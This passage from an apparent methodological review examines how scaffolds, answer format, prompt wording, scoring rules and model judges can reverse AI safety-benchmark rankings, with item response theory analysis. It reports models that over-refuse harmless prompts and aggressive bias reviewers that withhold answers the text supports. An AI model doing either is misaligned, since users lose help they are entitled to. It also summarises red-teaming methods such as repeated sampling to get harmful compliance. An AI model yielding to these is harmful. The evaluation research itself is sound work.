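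The comparison is further complicated because the two formats were scored differently. A program read the letter in each multiple-choice answer, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. Suppose a model half agrees with the user in a polite paragraph. A lenient judge might count the paragraph as independent, but in multiple choice the model would have to pick a side. The open-ended score would then be higher even if the model was just as inclined to agree. If the judge was also more lenient towards one model's writing style, the ranking could change too.

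Gringras checked the judge for leniency by having a language model audit 30 of the open-ended BBQ responses. The audit found none that the judge had wrongly passed. The lower MMLU score is also evidence that the judge was not lenient on every benchmark. However, the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so its strictness on MMLU is weak evidence of its strictness on sycophancy. Blind rescoring by people would be a stronger check, but Gringras has not done it.

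Other research finds that format can change a ranking. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave 360 BBQ gender items to three small models. They asked each question ten times per condition and tried all six orders of the options. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in open-ended form. This change was larger than the effect of reordering the options or asking for an explanation.

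Merzlyakova and colleagues argue that such differences are not solely measurement artifacts, because models behave differently in each format. In free text, for example, a model can avoid committing to an answer. But their scoring has a similar weakness to Gringras's. A fourth model sorted the free-text answers into the original options and grouped refusals, vague answers and off-topic replies under "unknown", which may lower the measured bias. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that behaviour changes. Two small models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, including ones they sometimes refused in open-ended form.

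### The wording of review prompts

The multi-agent critic keeps the answer options visible, so its effect on scores needs a different explanation. It lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ items whose passage contains the answer, and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous ones. This suggests the critic made the models less likely to name anyone.

Gringras tested whether the reviewer's instructions were responsible. Six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items with direct prompting and in three four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. The minimal chain used neutral wording, and the aggressive one pressed the model to look for bias (on BBQ) or popular misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent and leaves out the third, intermediate chain.

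| Model | BBQ, direct | BBQ, minimal chain | BBQ, aggressive bias check | TruthfulQA, direct | TruthfulQA, minimal chain | TruthfulQA, aggressive misconception check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 79.7 | 90.7 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama 4 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 79.3 | 87.7 |
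| DeepSeek | 91.3 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 91.7 |
| Mistral | 88.7 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 83.7 | 79.7 | 90.0 |

Compared with direct prompting, aggressive bias checking lowered BBQ accuracy for every model, by 2.3 pp (Opus) to 22.0 pp (Mistral). Aggressive misconception checking raised TruthfulQA accuracy for every model, by 0.4 pp (Opus) to 18.7 pp (Llama 4).

The minimal chain is the better baseline for judging the wording because it makes the same number of calls. The BBQ results are similar against this baseline, with the aggressive wording lowering Mistral's score by 22.6 pp and Opus's by 1.0 pp. On TruthfulQA, the choice of baseline matters for Llama 4, which gained 10.3 pp with the minimal chain. More than half of Llama 4's improvement therefore came from something other than the aggressive wording, perhaps just from going over the question a second time.

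Most of the accuracy loss on BBQ came from overcorrection. In the long version of the book-club item, the passage says that the 22-year-old forgot people's names, so the 22-year-old is the correct answer. A reviewer told to hunt for bias may object to linking forgetfulness with anyone's age and change the answer to "cannot be determined", which BBQ counts as wrong. On items whose passage contains the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% under direct prompting to 31.6% with aggressive checking. Mistral's accuracy on these items fell by 44 pp, DeepSeek's by 28 pp and GPT-5.2's by about 27 pp. An evaluator who saw only the overall BBQ score might conclude that bias checking had made the models more prejudiced, when mostly they were answering "unknown" too often.

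Older models show the same problem more severely. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Zhan and colleagues added a short debiasing phrase to the prompt of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ items rose from 36% to 90%, but on items with an answer in the passage it fell from 77% to 17%, because the model answered "unknown" on 77% of them. Yang and colleagues note that BBQ's standard bias score ignores "unknown" answers on these items, so the score can improve while the model becomes less useful. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) also reports that telling models to avoid bias raises accuracy on ambiguous items and sharply lowers it on the others.

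Another reviewer may repair some of the damage. In a small test with CrewAI, an agent framework, Gringras had DeepSeek answer 150 items. One agent's bias check overcorrected 29 answers, and an adjudicating agent restored 26 of them. Accuracy was 88.7% with the adjudicator and 80.7% in a system without one, though Gringras does not claim that the restored answers account for the difference.

The rankings change less than the scores do. Aggressive bias checking widens the gap between the best and worst BBQ scores from 7.6 to 27.3 pp, but only Llama 4 and GPT-5.2, which started 0.7 pp apart, swap places. Misconception checking narrows the TruthfulQA gap from 29.3 to 11.0 pp, and only Mistral and DeepSeek swap places. Neither pair has a clear gap both before and after the swap.

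Gringras presents these results as descriptive and did not run the statistical tests in the registered plan. The experiment also can't show why the aggressive wording works. It might focus a model on bias in particular, or it might just push the model toward a stricter decision, in which case an equally stern prompt about something else could have the same effect. The experiment didn't include a chain with stern but unrelated instructions, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

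### Longer reasoning

Scaffolds often make a model write more before it answers, which could lower its score by giving it more chances to abandon a good answer. Gringras tested this with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The system prompt, answer format and options stayed the same. Five models answered 100 TruthfulQA items, 50 BBQ items and 50 items on AI knowledge.

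Chain-of-thought prompting changed accuracy by between -0.4 pp (DeepSeek) and +5.5 pp (Gemini 3 Pro). On the same 200 items, map-reduce lowered accuracy by between 5.5 pp (Llama 4) and 30.0 pp (DeepSeek), so longer reasoning alone can't explain the map-reduce loss. Chain-of-thought prompting also hardly changed the order of the models. Llama 4 and DeepSeek swapped places, but they were within about 1 pp of each other with and without it.

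The two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable. The chain-of-thought figures leave out responses the program couldn't extract an answer from, while the map-reduce figures count all 200 items and have their own baseline. That might matter for a difference of a few points, but not for one of 30. The test is also less informative about GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that may already work through a problem before answering, and it didn't include the sycophancy items, where the models diverged most.

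The number of calls doesn't seem to explain the loss either. In the answer-format experiment, the four-call chain and direct prompting each produced 772 correct or safe multiple-choice answers out of 1,100. In open-ended form, the chain produced 837 and direct prompting 843. Unlike map-reduce, the chain included the full question in every call.

### Measurement artifact or real loss?

Gringras's interpretation has changed. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". Gringras argued that the loss was mostly an artifact of map-reduce removing the options from multiple-choice questions, because restoring the options recovers much of the loss and the scaffold effect disappears when the format stays fixed.

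In the current version of the paper, Gringras is more cautious and says the experiments can't show how much of the map-reduce loss comes from format and how much from reasoning. The fixed-format chain never broke a question into parts, so it could not test the effect of a scaffold that does.

The format explanation also doesn't fit the BBQ results well. DeepSeek scored 100% on BBQ in open-ended form, so turning the items into open-ended questions should not have hurt it. Yet under map-reduce, its share of biased answers on ambiguous items rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The workers may have lacked the passage as well as the options, or the reducer may have made errors when converting their replies back into an answer letter.

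Some of the changes under map-reduce can't be due to lost options, because the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts have none. The same judge also scored the responses in every configuration. Map-reduce made GPT-5.2 refuse fewer harmless prompts (37.1% instead of 57.1%), which raised its score. But it lowered Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%, or about 14 more failures in 125 prompts. That looks like a real loss of safety, although it is only one model on one benchmark.

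Gringras calls the overall map-reduce loss "operationally real" because anyone who tests these models in this scaffold will see it, but does not take it as straightforward evidence of weaker alignment. The loss matters to a company deploying the scaffold if its product would lose the same information. Chatbot users rarely supply lettered options, so that part of the loss may not carry over. But if an insurer's software sorts claims into "approve", "reject" and "refer to a person", and its workers never receive the third choice, they could make the same mistake as on BBQ, with real consequences for customers. Overcorrection is also a practical problem for anyone who adds an aggressive bias reviewer, since the model then withholds answers that the text supports.

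DeepSeek's last place under map-reduce is therefore a reason to avoid running it in a scaffold that splits questions this way, but it is much weaker evidence against using DeepSeek in a scaffold that passes the full question to every call.

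## Can prompt wording, sampling and scoring alone reverse a ranking?

Prompt wording, sampling and scoring alone can reverse a ranking, at least among small models with similar scores. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared three open models on five benchmarks, without scaffolds, varying only ordinary evaluation settings. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order, and on one benchmark the settings produced every possible ranking of the three. Decisions an evaluator makes after the models answer, such as how to treat unreadable answers, can also change the ranking.

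### Three models in 48 configurations

The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides TruthfulQA, BBQ and XSTest, Li and colleagues used ToxiGen, a test of implicit hate speech, and CrowS-Pairs, which measures preference for stereotyped sentences. They varied four settings:

- The prompt template was a bare question, a question preceded by an instruction to be careful and honest, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to think step by step.
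- Decoding was greedy, meaning the model always picks the likeliest next token, or used random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.
- The prompt contained zero, three or five worked examples.
- Scoring was free-form or by log-probability. In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and a program extracts the label. In log-probability scoring, a program calculates how likely the model is to produce each option and takes the likeliest as its answer.

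Log-probability scoring involves no sampling, so it is paired only with greedy decoding. That leaves 36 free-form and 12 log-probability configurations, or 48 in total. Only the 12 log-probability configurations work for CrowS-Pairs. Across three models and five benchmarks, there are 612 scores, which the paper calls cells. Each model answered the same 292 items on BBQ and 295 on each other benchmark in every configuration, so the choice of questions can't explain the differences between configurations.

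To measure how often two models change places, let N<sub>+</sub> be the number of configurations in which model A scores higher, N<sub>−</sub> the number in which model B does, and |C| the total number of configurations. The flip rate is

min(N<sub>+</sub>, N<sub>−</sub>) / |C|

The flip rate is the share of configurations that go against the more common order, so it can't exceed 0.5. If A leads in 25 of 48 configurations and B leads in 23, the flip rate is 23/48, or 0.479.

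A flip rate of zero means that no two configurations in the grid put a pair of models in strictly opposite orders. It doesn't cover configurations outside the grid, and it doesn't rule out ties. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, every pair of models has a flip rate of zero with only the most common settings, yet Li and colleagues count two different orders of the three models. They break ties alphabetically, so the second order must come from a tie.

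A flip rate above zero means that the ranking reversed at least once on these items, but it doesn't measure how large the leads were. A lead of 0.3 percentage points counts as much as a lead of 30. Two equally safe models would also tend to have a high flip rate, because chance would decide their order in each configuration.

The table shows the flip rate of the least stable pair of models on each benchmark. The number in parentheses is how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared.

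| Benchmark | All settings | Common settings only | Free-form scoring only | Log-probability scoring only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) | 0.361 (4) | 0.000 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | 0.000 (2) | n/a | 0.250 (3) |

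XSTest reaches all six orders despite a fairly low flip rate, because a single unusual configuration can add an order to the count.

The table shows only the least stable pairs, so it could exaggerate the problem. Li and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, averaged over all pairs of configurations. For two configurations, τ is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order under both, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. An average of 1 means the order never changes, and 0 means agreements and reversals are equally common. The average is 0.63 on CrowS-Pairs, between 0.13 and 0.16 on BBQ, ToxiGen and XSTest, and 0.05 on TruthfulQA. For these three models, then, the order in one TruthfulQA configuration is almost useless for predicting the order in another.

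### Checks on the reversals

To check whether unusual settings caused the reversals, Li and colleagues dropped the step-by-step template and sampling at temperature 0.7, the two settings with the weakest precedent in published safety evaluations. XSTest lost its sixth ranking order, which had depended on the higher temperature, and CrowS-Pairs had no reversals left. The other four benchmarks still had flip rates between 0.333 and 0.444.

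More seriously, the two scoring paths measure different things. Free-form scoring uses what the model writes, while log-probability scoring ranks a fixed list of options, much like the difference between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. With log-probability scoring alone, the three models rank in the same order on TruthfulQA in all 12 configurations, regardless of template or number of examples.

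Mixing free-form and log-probability scoring can raise the flip rate. Suppose A leads in 23 of the 36 free-form configurations and B in 13, which gives a rate of 0.361. If B also leads in all 12 log-probability configurations, the split becomes 25 to 23 and the rate rises to 0.479. Li and colleagues report these two rates for TruthfulQA. On ToxiGen and XSTest, however, free-form scoring alone gives a flip rate at least as high as the full grid, so mixing the two can't explain the flip rates there.

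The templates may also differ in whether they include the answer options. As printed in the paper, the two shorter templates have a slot only for the question, while the two longer ones also have a slot for the options. Unless the question slot already includes the options, some of the apparent effect of wording could come from missing options, as in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold.

Li and colleagues reran four TruthfulQA configurations on three random subsets, each with 80% of the items, to check whether a few odd items were responsible. Scores typically varied by 1.5 pp between subsets and by 3.8 pp at most, and no pair of models strictly reversed order. This is a mild test, because any two subsets share at least three-quarters of their items. New questions would probably produce more variation.

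In the same check, with the bare-question template, greedy decoding and no examples, free-form scoring put Yi first, Mistral second and Qwen last, with at least 15 pp between adjacent models. Log-probability scoring put Mistral first, Qwen second and Yi last. Yi's free-form lead is well beyond the roughly 9 pp that sampling error could explain on a subset of this size. The gaps were smaller under log-probability scoring, so Yi's last place is less certain than its first place under free-form scoring.

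Numerical precision mattered less. Li and colleagues stored each model weight in 4 bits so that the models would fit on consumer hardware. When they repeated 54 of the measurements in a 16-bit format, the median score changed by 1.7 pp, and the three models kept the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons. Some scores changed far more, such as Yi's on XSTest, which fell by 20.7 pp in one configuration.

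These are small models by current standards, and larger ones may be steadier on some benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B in a few configurations. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst configuration shrank from 34.6 to 6.8 pp for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 pp for Yi. On TruthfulQA it grew, from 49.4 to 63.1 pp for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 pp for Yi. Increasing model size therefore doesn't seem to remove the sensitivity by itself, but we can't tell from this study how often the settings would reorder frontier models.

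### The same settings in different software

Even an evaluator who copies another team's settings may get a different score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nominally identical settings in three evaluation packages. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM-lite and 67.7% in Inspect AI, a spread of 21.7 percentage points. On BBQ, which only two of the packages include, it scored 91.0% in HELM-lite and 68.3% in Inspect AI.

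On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of full answers, HELM-lite ranks each answer joined to the question, and Inspect AI compares the probabilities of the option letters. The packages also format the prompts differently, and each drew its own 300 questions. These results don't show how much each difference contributed, and because they cover only one model, they can't show a change in ranking. But they are a good reason not to compare one model's published HELM-lite score with another's from Inspect AI.

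Bugs can have similar effects. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' code cut off the end of long prompts, which removed the test question from some prompts with worked examples. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed individual scores by as much as 51 pp. Yi's average score rose by 3.5 pp, while Qwen's and Mistral's fell by 1 pp or less. Bugs that affect models this unequally could easily change their order.

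### Misread and unreadable answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from simple scoring rules that mark correct answers as wrong. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores and rankings were considerably more stable. The same problem could affect the results of Li and colleagues, who used a program to extract free-form answers. When they kept only the configurations in which the program found a label in at least 95% of every model's answers, the results barely changed, and all six orders still appeared on XSTest. However, this check would not catch cases where the program extracted the wrong label.

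Gringras ran into this problem in a side test of agent frameworks. When the scoring program couldn't find a clearly marked answer, it looked for any capital letter standing alone. In a reply that began "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as "I". One framework, CrewAI, usually returned a single letter, while the OpenAI Agents SDK returned 765 characters on average, so the bug mostly lowered the SDK's score. The gap between them on questions about AI was 48 pp with the bug and 15 pp after Gringras restricted the program to valid option letters.

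The main study used a different program without this bug, but its rule for extracting answers still affected Llama 4's score. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and may mention several options before it answers. Taking the last marked answer instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy without a scaffold from 76.7% to 93.0%. The other models hardly changed. In the experiment on review prompts, the other five models scored between 88.7% and 96.3% on BBQ under direct prompting, so the choice of rule could move Llama 4 from a distant last place to the middle of the group.

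Some answers remain unreadable under any rule. Gringras counted them as unsafe in the main analysis and also reported results without them. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, this choice alone swaps one pair of neighbouring models in every configuration:

| Configuration | Unreadable answers count as unsafe | Unreadable answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Mistral leads DeepSeek by 0.3 pp | DeepSeek leads Mistral by 1.0 pp |
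| ReAct | GPT-5.2 leads DeepSeek by 1.5 pp | DeepSeek leads GPT-5.2 by 0.3 pp |
| Multi-agent critic | GPT-5.2 leads DeepSeek by 1.2 pp | DeepSeek leads GPT-5.2 by 0.8 pp |
| Map-reduce | Llama 4 leads Mistral by 1.9 pp | Mistral leads Llama 4 by 0.3 pp |

All of these leads are within sampling error, so neither rule establishes which model is safer. The choice of rule can have a larger effect on an individual score. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's answers were unreadable. Opus loses 14.7 pp relative to direct prompting if those answers are counted as unsafe, and 10.7 pp if they are dropped.

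Neither rule is clearly right. An unreadable answer may be a formatting failure that has nothing to do with safety. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's may have been cut short. When Gringras reached the model through OpenRouter, where a 1,024-token output limit applied, 3.0% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through Google's Vertex AI. But if a model tends to produce unreadable answers on the hardest items, dropping those answers makes it look safer than it is. Reporting both scores at least shows when a ranking depends on which rule is used.

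### Keyword rules and model judges

An earlier version of Gringras's paper departed from its registered plan by detecting free-text refusals with keyword rules instead of using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The two methods agreed poorly on the same 11,622 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Gringras compared the methods on five exploratory findings and concluded that the keyword rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, the keyword rules flagged 39.3% of sub-calls as leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. The keyword rules also showed DeepSeek becoming 14.2 pp softer on borderline requests, whereas the judge found a shift of 3.6 pp in the opposite direction. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces refusals of harmless prompts held up, with a reduction of 15.3 pp according to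 the keyword rules and 13.7 pp according to the judge.

Gringras attributes the errors to long agent reasoning, which keyword rules can misclassify as partial compliance. Such errors can look like scaffold effects. None of the five findings is a ranking of models, but an error of nearly 18 pp for DeepSeek alone would change its place in most of the rankings discussed so far.

A model judge is probably better, though its reliability is uncertain too. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini on 94.7% of 3,451 scored rows (kappa 0.86). In a separate check, GPT-5.2 rescored 50 responses from the XSTest and OR-Bench mix, and kappa was only 0.49. That sample was small and weighted towards long responses, which may be harder to judge.

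The wording of the judge's prompt can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when researchers paraphrased the judge's instructions on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, models changed rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, and the average τ was 0.18. Rankings were steadier on summaries and dialogue, but the top model still sometimes changed. The judges' agreement with people was largely unaffected, so a good agreement rate does not guarantee a stable ranking. These were not safety benchmarks, and each ranking used only 100 samples per task, so close scores may account for some of the changes.

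### When attack success rates are comparable

Red-teaming studies, which try to provoke harmful behaviour, usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of these rates are unsound. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

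The first condition fails when studies allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or 98%. The new attack might still be better, but we can't tell from these two success rates.

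Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks on the same model, although it used a different judge.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt, while model B always complies with one request in ten and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, the success rates are 5% for A and 10% for B, so A looks safer. With 50 attempts, A's rate rises to 92% and B's stays at 10%, so B looks safer. Both rankings are correct, but the first matters more for an accidental or one-off request and the second for a persistent attacker.

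Even with equal numbers of attempts, a comparison can fail the second condition if the requests aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from one dataset that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were plainly allowed. A model that sensibly answers the two allowed prompts would look less safe.

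The judge can also make different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. The models appear to be 14 pp apart only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

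If evaluators know the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, they can recover the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. In the example, this gives 50% for both models. Estimating the TPR and FPR requires trusted labels for each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely report judge performance separately for each model.

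Bai and colleagues found that the ranking of GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 reversed between agent programs. This result fits the first condition well, because every model faced the same jobs the same number of times. The second condition is harder to confirm. The judge agreed well with rule-based checks overall, but its errors could still be concentrated in one model or one program. Judge error would have to be large to explain clear leads in opposite directions, though the example above shows that it can create a 14 pp gap, about the size of GLM's lead in Nanobot.

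## Which scaffold effects can reorder models, according to item response theory?

According to item response theory (IRT), a scaffold can reverse the models' true order only if it changes the difficulty of questions more for some models than for others, or the benchmark measures more than one trait. IRT is a family of statistical models that test designers use for exams such as the SAT. It predicts each response from a trait of the respondent and properties of the question.

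### The two-parameter model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the two-parameter logistic model for their safety benchmarks, as did Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. It gives the probability that a language model handles an item safely:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The latent trait θ is the model's unobserved level of whatever the benchmark measures. The item's difficulty b is the trait level at which half of responses are safe, and its discrimination a is how sharply the probability of a safe response rises around that level.

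As an invented example, suppose model A has θ = 1 and model B has θ = 0. The last column is explained below.

| Item | a | b | A's chance of a safe response | B's chance | Information about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | -2 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 37.8% | 26.9% | 0.06 |
| Expected score | | | 68.7% | 47.3% | |

Item 2 separates the models best, because its difficulty lies between their traits and its discrimination is high.

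A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it fits safety data poorly. In each of their eight benchmarks, estimated discriminations varied about tenfold, and statistical tests rejected the assumption that they were equal.

### Estimating traits and items

Analysts estimate θ, a and b from a table of ones and zeros with a row for each model and a column for each item. They choose the values that make the table most probable. The table alone doesn't determine the scale, because adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually settle this by assuming that θ follows a standard normal distribution across models.

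Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated the item parameters by averaging over the normal distribution of θ, a method called marginal maximum likelihood. They then kept those parameters fixed and took the most probable θ for each model, given its responses and that distribution.

The assumed distribution is a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone sees the data. Without priors, some estimates are infinite. If a model handles every item safely, a higher θ always fits better. If an item perfectly separates the safer models from the rest, a higher a always fits better because it makes the curve steeper. Both patterns easily arise by chance when there are few models.

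Even with up to 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed priors on the item parameters. To check this, they split the models into two random halves, fitted each half separately, and followed the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Gringras tested six models, far too few to reliably estimate a separate discrimination for each of 2,617 items.

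IRT usually ranks models in nearly the same order as raw scores do. On the six safety benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, the rank correlation between estimated θ and safety score was at least 0.97. The two orders can differ slightly because the estimate of θ gives more weight to items with high discrimination.

### Information and standard error

Fisher information measures how much one item narrows the estimate of θ. For a response x (1 if safe, 0 if not), the log-likelihood is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ simplifies to a(x − P). Fisher information is the average of that slope squared. The average of (x − P)² is P(1 − P), which gives

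I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item is therefore most informative when the model has an even chance of handling it safely, and doubling the item's discrimination quadruples its maximum information. In the example, item 2 provides more than seven times as much information about A as the other two items combined.

If the responses are independent once θ is known, information adds up across items. The standard error of the estimated trait is then approximately

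SE(θ) = 1 / √(I<sub>1</sub>(θ) + I<sub>2</sub>(θ) + … + I<sub>n</sub>(θ))

The three items give a total information of 0.89 for A, and therefore a standard error of 1.06, which is too large to reliably distinguish two models one unit apart. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.11 for A and 0.10 for B. A's one-unit lead would then be nearly seven times the standard error of the difference.

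### Why a common shift keeps the order

The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P), which is positive whenever a is positive. Since A has the higher θ, it has a better chance than B on every item and therefore a higher expected score on any set of items. This holds for any b and any positive a, so A still has the higher expected score if a scaffold changes the items' difficulties and discriminations, as long as the new values are the same for both models and the discriminations stay positive.

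Suppose a scaffold raises the difficulty of item 2 from 0.5 to 1.5 and halves the discrimination of item 1. A's expected score falls from 68.7% to 48.8%, and B's falls from 47.3% to 34.9%. A stays ahead even though it loses 19.9 percentage points and B loses only 12.4.

The example also shows that unequal losses don't prove that a scaffold affects models differently. The scaffold changed the items identically for A and B, but even after converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), A's score falls by 0.83 and B's by 0.51. A reversal of the true rates is stronger evidence, because a common change to the items can't reverse the models' order when there is a single trait.

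The argument works for any curve that rises with θ. If a bug replaced 30% of every model's answers with random guesses, each lead would shrink by 30% but the true order would stay the same.

It does require positive discriminations. An item has a negative discrimination if models with a higher θ fail it more often. Harmless prompts would have negative discriminations in a test whose θ mostly reflects how readily a model refuses.

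Both models must also run in the same configuration. If A runs in a difficult scaffold and B in an easy one, an effect common to all models can put B ahead.

Finally, the result concerns true rates, so observed scores can still reverse by chance. A common shift can make such reversals more likely. If a scaffold halves every item's discrimination, an item whose difficulty matches the model's trait provides a quarter as much information, and a test made up of such items has twice the standard error.

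### Model-specific shifts

To let a scaffold affect models differently, add a shift δ<sub>ms</sub>, the amount by which scaffold s raises or lowers the trait that model m shows:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ<sub>m</sub> + δ<sub>ms</sub> − b))

In the scaffold, A performs like a model with trait θ<sub>A</sub> + δ<sub>A</sub>, and B like one with θ<sub>B</sub> + δ<sub>B</sub>. B overtakes A when

δ<sub>B</sub> − δ<sub>A</sub> > θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>

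In the example, A leads by 1. If the scaffold lowers A by 0.9 and leaves B unchanged, A still leads by 0.1. If it also raises B by 0.3, the shifts differ by 1.2 and B leads by 0.2.

Gringras's map-reduce results give a rough idea of real effect sizes. The next table compares safety scores under direct prompting and map-reduce, converted to log-odds as if all items were identical with a discrimination of 1.

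| A and B | Items | A's lead, direct | δ<sub>A</sub> | δ<sub>B</sub> | δ<sub>B</sub> − δ<sub>A</sub> | A's lead, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 | All | 1.04 | -0.92 | +0.04 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek and Llama 4 | All | 0.15 | -0.65 | +0.04 | 0.69 | -0.54 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | Sycophancy | 0.26 | -0.70 | +0.13 | 0.84 | -0.58 |
| Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro | All but sycophancy | 0.60 | -1.43 | +0.09 | 1.52 | -0.92 |

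Opus only just stays ahead of Llama 4, because its initial lead was slightly larger than the difference between the shifts. In the other rows, that difference is at least two and a half times the initial lead. These shifts are approximate, and as the earlier example showed, some of the difference between two models' shifts could come from common changes to the items. But a common change on a single trait can't account for a true reversal.

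Map-reduce can affect models differently even though its code is the same for every model, because each model writes its own sub-questions and so answers different prompts.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) estimated such shifts more directly for a capability benchmark. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and reasoning. Starace then fitted a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each question, which acts as its difficulty, and terms for the model, the scaffold and their interaction. The analysis rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally (χ² = 82.95 with 8 degrees of freedom).

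After excluding runs affected by a software fault, Starace found that the two more structured scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.7's log-odds of success by 1.20 and 1.29 compared with ReAct. Most of the other models gained significantly less. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus by about 13 percentage points in ReAct, but Opus led by about 9 points in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

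This reversal is uncertain. There were only 86 questions, so sampling error could explain either lead. Counting the faulty runs as failures also puts Opus back behind Gemini, and the ReAct agent had different tools from the others. The estimates still suggest that a scaffold can shift a current model by more than one unit of log-odds.

### More than one trait

A scaffold can also reorder models by changing which trait the items draw on. With two traits, the model becomes

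P(safe) = σ(a<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> − d)

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the item's discriminations on each trait and d sets its overall difficulty. Suppose θ<sub>1</sub> is resistance to bias and θ<sub>2</sub> is skill at assembling an answer from fragments. A has 2 units of the first and 0 of the second, B has 0.5 and 1, and d is 1.

| Setting | a<sub>1</sub> | a<sub>2</sub> | A's chance | B's chance |
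|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Scaffold | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 68% |

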